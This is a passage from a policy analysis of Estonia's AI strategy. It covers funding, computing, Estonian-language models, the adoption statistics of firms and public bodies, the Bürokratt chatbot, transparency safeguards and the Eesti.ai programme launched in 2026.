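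Staffing and research incentives were also constraints. The ministry wrote that universities had too few lecturers and could not afford many leading specialists from abroad. Research was funded project by project, which made it hard to build lasting centres, and researchers had more reason to do basic research than the applied work companies wanted. Figures from Russo and colleagues are consistent with this preference for basic research. Estonian researchers' AI publications rose from 18 in 2015 to 292 in 2024, but there was only one AI-related patent application in 2022–2023.

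Most of the training money went to general IT skills. Besides the 1,100 specialists, the Ministry of Education planned practical courses for 500 managers of small and medium-sized companies (€1 million) and IT modules in at least five other fields of study (about €1.5 million). AI awareness programmes had €400,000 for residents and €1.2 million for companies and schools. The ministry was also negotiating for tools worth about €500,000 that would take over teachers' simpler tasks.

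Estonia relies largely on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, for heavy computing. Its 1% share of the machine includes the equivalent of 194 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI models) running continuously. By the end of 2023, Estonian users had used only about 40% of their allocation, and everyone who wanted computing time had received it. The ministry expected full use between 2024 and 2027. Estonia's access ends in 2027 unless it joins the successor project. Data-protection rules also limit which data users can process on LUMI.

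Estonia contributes about €1 million a year to the administrative costs of the EU's supercomputing partnership. Another €600,000 a year maintains basic services at ETAIS, the universities' shared computing centre. The ministry also ordered a study of the country's computing capacity and needs, due in the third quarter of 2024. A 2025 report by the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which Russo and colleagues describe, seems to be the result. It is based on an assessment of supply and demand and sets out plans for an "AI gigafactory", a large computing centre where Estonia could process sensitive data securely.

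### Estonian-language technology

Large language models are trained mostly on text in English and other widely spoken languages, and the ministry feared that Estonian would fall behind. It made the Institute of the Estonian Language responsible for the foundation model promised in the White Paper. The text collection for training the model was to grow from 4 billion words at the end of 2023 to 15 billion, and the high-quality corpus within it from 2.6 billion to 7 billion.

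The ministry also set targets of 20 institutions using the state's machine-translation service, Tõlkevärav, up from none, and 30 using its speech recognition, up from three. The translation service had a budget of €626,000, and the institute had another €292,000 to assess the quality of language models and data.

The two largest tasks, the 15-billion-word collection and the foundation model, had no confirmed budget, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications left the additional funding for both to be decided later. The language-technology programme, at €1.6 million a year, could cover some of the work on the model, but it also paid for research, training and cooperation across the field. The deadline for the collection was unclear because the task list gives the end of 2025 and the indicators give the end of 2026.

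Russo and colleagues found no large language model credited to Estonian developers. Estonia had instead given Meta a large amount of text to train its models on Estonian. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, more than 1,300 models had been trained on Estonian, but only 99 were tailored to it, all adapted from models for other languages. Russo and colleagues recommend investing in the ability to adapt models, and question how necessary it is for a small country to build its own. Adapting an existing model costs much less and may serve users equally well, but it leaves Estonia dependent on foreign developers for the underlying technology.

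For 2025, the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs and the institute planned to map the public sector's language data and prepare funding to make it accessible. They also planned to set requirements for text in state information systems so that developers could use it to train generative models.

### The data action plan for 2024–2025

A separate two-year plan, *Andmete tegevuskava 2024* (2024), covers the data that AI depends on. It gives no total budget, but its tasks add up to about €28 million. Almost half of this was for two tasks that have counterparts in the AI plan: a data competence centre (€7.2 million) and long-term data plans in at least 30 public bodies (€6.4 million). Another €5.8 million was for designing and testing a model of the data economy, including the planned data marketplace, by the end of 2026.

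The remaining tasks were more practical. Statistics Estonia had about €915,000 to help institutions describe their data and manage its quality. The Information System Authority was to introduce RIHAKE, the tool for describing an institution's data, in at least eight institutions by the end of 2024. It was also to merge the open-data portal with the register of state information systems, so that people could search for public data in one place. A €2.3 million task covered both supporting Estonian language technology and identifying further valuable datasets, so some of the money for language data may have come from that budget.

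### The change of ministry

The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs took over AI policy in January 2025, according to the National Audit Office, which gives no reason for the change. The Ministry of Justice had already shared responsibility for the legal tasks, including preparing Estonia for the AI Act, so the change brought this legal work and the development of public-sector AI under one ministry.

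The new ministry also inherited delayed work, including the bill on automated administrative decisions, which had been due by the end of 2024. The auditors urged the ministry to do more to remove obstacles for institutions, particularly by helping them apply the law. Data-protection rules had delayed or stopped some projects, and institutions that did not know the rules well sometimes gave up.

By 2026, the government's approach had become more prescriptive in some respects. Russo and colleagues describe a framework under development that includes a national AI centre, a register of AI systems and mandatory transparency requirements. The 2024 plan had only promised to study whether transparency should be compulsory. They also report a proposal for a binding list of ten processes that public bodies would have to automate, including meeting memos, translations and the paperwork for small purchases.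 This resembles the Government Office's advice in March 2024 to start with simple tasks and existing tools. The national centre was still being developed, although the action plan had budgeted €9.8 million for a competence centre to support institutions from 2025.

The Government Office has since taken a larger role in AI policy. In January 2026 it began hosting Eesti.ai, a new programme led by Kirke Maar, a former head of AIRE. The Government of Estonia's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* describes the programme as a way to strengthen existing projects and lists the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs as responsible for public-sector AI applications.

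## Results against the targets, and the Eesti.ai programme of 2026

### Companies using AI

Estonian companies have taken up AI quickly since the ministry drafted the White Paper. The share of firms using AI rose from 5.2% in 2023 to 13.9% in 2024 and 23.4% in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026), Estonia had planned to reach 20% in 2025, which was also the EU average that year.

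| Share of firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | EU average, 2025 | Estonia's goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 5.2% | 13.9% | 23.4% | 20.0% | 75% |
| Using data analytics | 25.6% | – | 56.0% | 39.9% | 75% |
| Using cloud services | 52.6% | – | 56.2% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Using at least one of the three | 60.6% | – | 75.0% | 63.2% | – |

Estonia has therefore already reached the EU's target for 2030, since the EU counts firms that use any one of the three technologies. Estonia's own goal of 75% for AI alone is much further away. Reaching it from 23.4% in five years would require an increase of about 10.3 percentage points a year, somewhat more than the increases of 8.7 and 9.5 points in the last two years.

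Estonia does not seem to have published a 2026 figure for the share of firms using AI yet, but Finland and Latvia have. In Finland the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia it rose by 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). If Estonia's growth was between the two, 30–40% of its firms now use AI, comfortably above the action plan's interim goal of 26% by the end of 2026.

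Finland's growth suggests that 75% by 2030 is possible, but the share of all Estonian firms using AI would have to exceed the 2025 share in even the most advanced groups. Russo and colleagues put the 2025 share at about 53% among firms with at least 250 employees, a third among medium-sized firms and a fifth among small ones. It was 57% in information and communication, below the EU average of 62%, and 52% in professional, scientific and technical services, well above the EU average of about 40%. Construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants were also ahead of their EU peers, although fewer than one in four firms in the last two sectors used AI, while energy and waste management were behind.

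Most firms use AI for marketing, sales and administration. Only 4% use it to improve production, according to Statistics Estonia (2025). Large Estonian firms also use AI less in research and development than their EU counterparts do. Russo and colleagues point out that AI in production usually needs costly equipment and has to work with older systems, whereas a firm can start using an office tool through the cloud.

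### Ready-made tools or policy?

Most of the increase probably came from ready-made generative AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of firms using AI rose by 9.5 points in Estonia and about 6.5 points across the EU, so only about 3 points of Estonia's growth that year have to be explained by factors specific to Estonia. Text generators such as ChatGPT were the most common AI technology in Estonia, used by 15% of firms. Only 4% used machine learning, the category closest to the custom-built systems that AIRE helps manufacturers test.

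AIRE is also too small to explain much of the rise. According to the Commission, AIRE supported over 270 small and medium-sized firms in its first three-year term, helped them attract €62 million in public and private investment, and trained more than 1,200 employees. Statistics Estonia surveyed 3,400 firms, so Estonia has at least that many firms with ten or more employees, and the rise since 2023 means that at least 600 more of them use AI. Even if every AIRE client had adopted AI, most of the new users would not have been AIRE clients.

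Some evidence does suggest that policy helped. Tiina Pärson, an analyst at Statistics Estonia, credits closer cooperation between research institutions and companies with bringing AI solutions to market faster. OSKA, Estonia's programme for forecasting skills needs, found that AI use grew fastest in education and entertainment, but the machinery, metal and electronics industries came soon after, and manufacturers are AIRE's main clients. Policy may have affected how deeply some manufacturers use AI more than how many firms use it, and the adoption rate does not measure depth.

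For the same reason, the rate is a weak guide to productivity. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a factory or writes advertisements with a chatbot. The Foresight Centre, parliament's think tank, has warned that Estonian firms may use AI only for individual tasks and miss the gains they expect, according to the technology news site am.ee. Uku Varblane, the centre's head of research, said that automation raises productivity by 6–9% on average, and by 19% in manufacturing and 23% in knowledge-intensive services when firms also reorganise their work. Reorganising may not cause the whole difference, since better-managed firms may be more likely to do both, but the figures suggest why subscriptions alone might change little.

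The Commission also highlights a November 2025 study of AI and workforce skills, which found a growing gap between companies that are advancing quickly and smaller ones that sell mainly in Estonia. The companies that succeeded with AI already had well-ordered, secure data.

### Data and skills

Data analytics has grown even faster than AI. The share of firms using it more than doubled in two years and needs to rise by only about 4 points a year to reach 75% by 2030. The White Paper's baseline of 10% for big data is not comparable with these figures. Of the two available series, Statistics Estonia's is lower, rising from 19% to 49%, possibly because it excludes firms that pay others to analyse their data. Both series show a rise of 30 points, against fewer than 7 in the EU as a whole. Such a large rise may partly reflect a change in how firms understood the question.

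Much less evidence is available on the state's own data. No results seem to have been published for the goal of having 50% of public bodies at data-maturity level 4, and there is no published measurement of the reporting burden, which the ministry wanted to cut by 70%. The White Paper draft cites Estonia's third place in the EU's open-data ranking, which is a good result but weak evidence of the quality of the registers that agencies use every day.

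The state has at least funded the software that automatic reporting needs. The Commission lists a €5 million grant scheme for new business software that exchanges data securely. Each project must include a state agency or local authority, so that the software works with national systems, and several companies must be able to use the software. Three smaller schemes, worth €6 million in total, help firms automate processes, manage data or install existing software.

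In 2025, 62.5% of people aged 16–74 had at least basic digital skills, the same as two years earlier, although Estonia had planned for 67%. Among those aged 55–74, the share was 34%, below the EU average of 43%. The share of IT specialists in the workforce fell from 7.2% to 6.8% in a year.

The Commission calls the shortage of specialists one of the main barriers to Estonia's digital plans. Estonia has the EU's highest share of IT graduates, but new graduates struggle to find jobs because employers want experienced people and often lack the resources to train juniors. The 2024–2026 action plan's target of training 1,100 IT specialists therefore addresses only part of the problem, unless the courses also help people advance to senior work.

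### Public bodies

The government wanted 300 AI solutions in use and 85 institutions using AI by the end of 2026, but there is no up-to-date count of either. Russo and colleagues, writing in 2026, still give the figures from the end of 2023, which were more than 130 projects and about 60 authorities. They describe the projects as pilots, which is another reason to doubt that all of them were ever in regular use.

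The best recent evidence on results comes from a joint audit by the audit offices of 12 countries, including France, Switzerland, Latvia and Albania. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and compared the countries using more than 92 common questions. According to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), AI in the public sector was at an early stage and had not yet significantly improved service quality, speed of decisions or costs. Estonian state authorities were at a fairly similar level to their counterparts in the other countries. That is a modest result for a government that wants to lead the world in the quality of its public administration, although the audit ended before the 2026 programmes could show any effect.

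The auditors listed Estonian institutions' limited awareness of what AI could do in their field as a main obstacle, alongside problems with data, skills and legal requirements. The ministry had offered courses and advice to raise awareness of AI's uses under the second and third action plans.

The White Paper's indicator for efficiency gains still has no published result, and the state's IT has become more expensive. In a separate report on IT spending, the National Audit Office of Estonia (2025) found that running costs in the institutions it examined rose from €38 million in 2019 to €77 million in 2024, while staff costs rose from €40 million to €97 million. AI accounts for an unknown and probably small part of this increase, but rising costs make it harder for institutions to maintain AI tools once their grants end.

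In 2026 the government set a new goal of cutting the cost of digital public services by at least €425 million by 2030. The institutions in the audit spent about €257 million on IT investment, running costs and staff in 2024, so the €425 million probably covers several years or includes the value of officials' time.

The proposed binding list of ten processes to automate could also save money. Russo and colleagues attribute the list to the White Paper, but its origin is uncertain. The ministry may have added it in response to the Government Office's March 2024 comments.

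### Bürokratt

The Ministry of Economic Affairs set out the idea for Bürokratt in 2020. Agencies had been building separate chatbots, so people had to know which agency ran a service before they could ask about it. *Bürokratt*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants, adds that these chatbots took a lot of work because staff had to teach each one a fixed set of questions and answers and update it by hand. With Bürokratt, a person would ask an ordinary question in Estonian and get either an answer or a referral to the right institution. The Information System Authority (RIA) developed it with a Microsoft engineering team and Net Group.

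Accounts differ on how much it can do. Russo and colleagues write that it can help fill in forms, retrieve personal data with the user's consent and start an application for a benefit. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler service that helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative if it can't help. RIA runs the system, so its description is probably closer to what most users experience.

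Institutions have been slow to adopt Bürokratt. The ministry counted eight at the end of 2023 and wanted 100 institutions and 180 services by the end of 2026. Technology Record (2025) gave the number of institutions as six in its winter issue, but it may have used an old figure or confused institutions with services, of which six were connected in 2023. In June 2026 the Commission wrote only of "several" institutions. On this evidence the government has almost certainly missed the target of 100. It is also hard to judge whether the €5.8 million budgeted for 2024–2026 was well spent, because it is unclear how many people use Bürokratt and what each conversation costs.

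The government still aims to have chatbots that can help with every digital public service by 2030, but it is changing the design. From 2026, each institution is to have its own AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agents will work together in one network, so that people can still start from a single place. Each institution should be able to adapt its agent to its own services, but if it also has to maintain the agent, some of the work that Bürokratt was supposed to remove could return.

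### Safeguards

The algorithm transparency standard has made the most visible progress of the safeguards promised in the White Paper. By early 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs had a form in which institutions describe the algorithms they use. It asked them to return forms by 14 February 2025 for algorithms already in use, and planned to publish the forms together on its AI website, kratid.ee. One example is RIA's form for Bürokratt, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*. The ministry kept the form short enough to complete in an hour, which makes it easy for institutions to take part but limits how much an outsider can learn about a complicated system.

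The target is to describe 60 algorithms, but the number described so far is uncertain. Mandatory transparency rules, a register of AI systems and the testing sandboxes were still under development when Russo and colleagues wrote in 2026, although the action plan had set a mid-2025 deadline for the new sandbox service. RIA leads a project called Aruait ("reason reserve"), which is meant to make AI assistants safe for officials to use across the public sector.

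The White Paper's two trust indicators, on people who avoid services because of concerns about data or AI, have no published results. The closest available evidence is a 2026 EU survey in which 36% of Estonians named wrong or inaccurate information, and 35% named privacy, as reasons they did not use generative AI more. Even so, 47% had used generative AI in 2025, compared with 33% in the EU as a whole.

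### Eesti.ai and its council

Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched Eesti.ai on 27 January 2026. Its main aim is to use AI throughout the economy to raise the value of people's work, essentially doubling it by 2035. As Apolitical's *Eesti.ai* explains, the workforce is no longer growing, so Estonia cannot expand its economy simply by employing more people. Pressure also comes from a fall in relative labour productivity, which Russo and colleagues put at about 89% of the EU average in 2021 and 79% in 2025.

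An advisory council of entrepreneurs and experts reports to the Prime Minister. Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs the council, and its members include the entrepreneurs Taavi Madiberk, Sten Tamkivi, Linnar Viik and Kaspar Korjus. The council is a government commission, and the Prime Minister attends all its meetings, according to estonia.ee's *Estonia launches AI initiative to double productivity*. A team in the Government Office runs the programme from day to day with a working group from several ministries.

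Tamkivi said at the launch that the council wanted a small number of important projects that could achieve something significant within 18 months. In April 2026 it approved 15, each of which must show measurable gains in time, cost or quality. o-mag.eu's *Estonia's ambition* describes several of them:

- AI tools for family doctors' information system and for ambulance crews, to halve the time they spend on documentation
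- grants of €100,000 to €500,000 for companies developing AI, mainly in industry, robotics and healthcare
- vouchers of €20,000 with which companies can quickly test and adopt AI
- AI workshops for 100,000 people within 18 months
- 10,000 human evaluations of language models' answers, to improve how well open models understand Estonian language and culture
- a study of how much computing power Estonia needs at home

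Eesti.ai also builds on AI Leap, a programme that gives upper-secondary students and teachers free access to AI learning tools. AI Leap covers 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers, and was due to expand to vocational schools in 2026.

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which leads the work on language models, has since launched a public leaderboard that compares how well models handle Estonian. The Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* presents it as a way for public bodies, schools and companies to choose suitable models. The institute argues that adopting models built elsewhere is not enough and that Estonia must also supply good training data. Michal has announced that Estonia will be the first country to create digital identities for AI agents.

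### Money and growth targets

The first phase has about €18 million in new money. Apolitical, citing Estonian Public Broadcasting, reports €10.98 million from a supplementary state budget and €7 million for business support. The €7 million would pay for either 14 to 70 development grants or 350 vouchers. The programme can also draw on existing support schemes and EU funds, so €18 million is not the full cost.

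The government expects Eesti.ai to help the economy grow by 25% in five years and 50% in ten (about 4.1% a year), which would add €20 billion by 2035. Apolitical reports that in April Michal gave a narrower estimate of 1–2% a year, or €400–800 million, if Estonia leads Europe in adopting AI within ten years. That would amount to 10–22% over a decade. Russo and colleagues cite OECD research with a lower range, 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or roughly 4–9% over a decade. On either estimate, most of the 50% would have to come from other sources.

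The two main goals are also hard to reconcile. If the economy grew by half while the value of each person's work doubled, the amount of work would have to shrink by a quarter. Estonia's workforce is ageing, but a decline of that size by 2035 is very unlikely. The government may be measuring the value of work in current prices and growth after inflation, in which case doubling the value of work is considerably easier than it sounds.

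### Criticism

IES (2026), a Polish institute that studies Central Europe, asked in a May commentary whether Eesti.ai's expected effects were feasible, how society would share the gains and how legitimate the decision-making was. The concern about legitimacy is understandable, since the council that chose the projects includes people from start-ups, venture capital funds, technology companies and industry, and several of the projects support companies in those fields. But their experience is also the reason for having such a council. The Commission's criticism was milder. It wrote in June that Eesti.ai was still in its initial stages and needed to be defined further to reach its goals.

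Kirke Maar, who leads the Government Office team, has acknowledged risks such as discriminatory results, excessive use of personal data and people not knowing that an automated tool was used on them. Eesti Elu reports that the programme will pay for more capacity at the office of the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who checks whether laws and public bodies respect people's rights. This gives Eesti.ai outside oversight that none of the White Paper's three main safeguards provides, although the extra capacity will not in itself give the Chancellor new powers over AI systems.

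### The White Paper and plans after 2026

Eesti.ai measures success differently from the White Paper, which it does not replace. Under the White Paper's adoption goal, a firm that subscribes to a chatbot counts as much as one that automates its production, but one firm that automates could easily contribute more towards Eesti.ai's growth goal than ten that subscribe to a chatbot. The programme also has its own council, targets and money. The Government Office warned in 2024 that the White Paper could create a parallel chain of management. It now hosts Eesti.ai, which carries a similar risk.

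The Digital Society Development Plan 2035, which the government approved in May 2026 to replace the Digital Agenda 2030, may reduce that risk. It keeps the White Paper's vision of a leading data economy and an AI-powered state, and the Commission treats Eesti.ai as working alongside it towards the same growth goal. But the plan aims for widespread use of AI in companies and the public sector by 2035, five years later than the White Paper. The government does not appear to have dropped the 75% goals for 2030 or to have published a fourth AI action plan to follow the one that ends this month.
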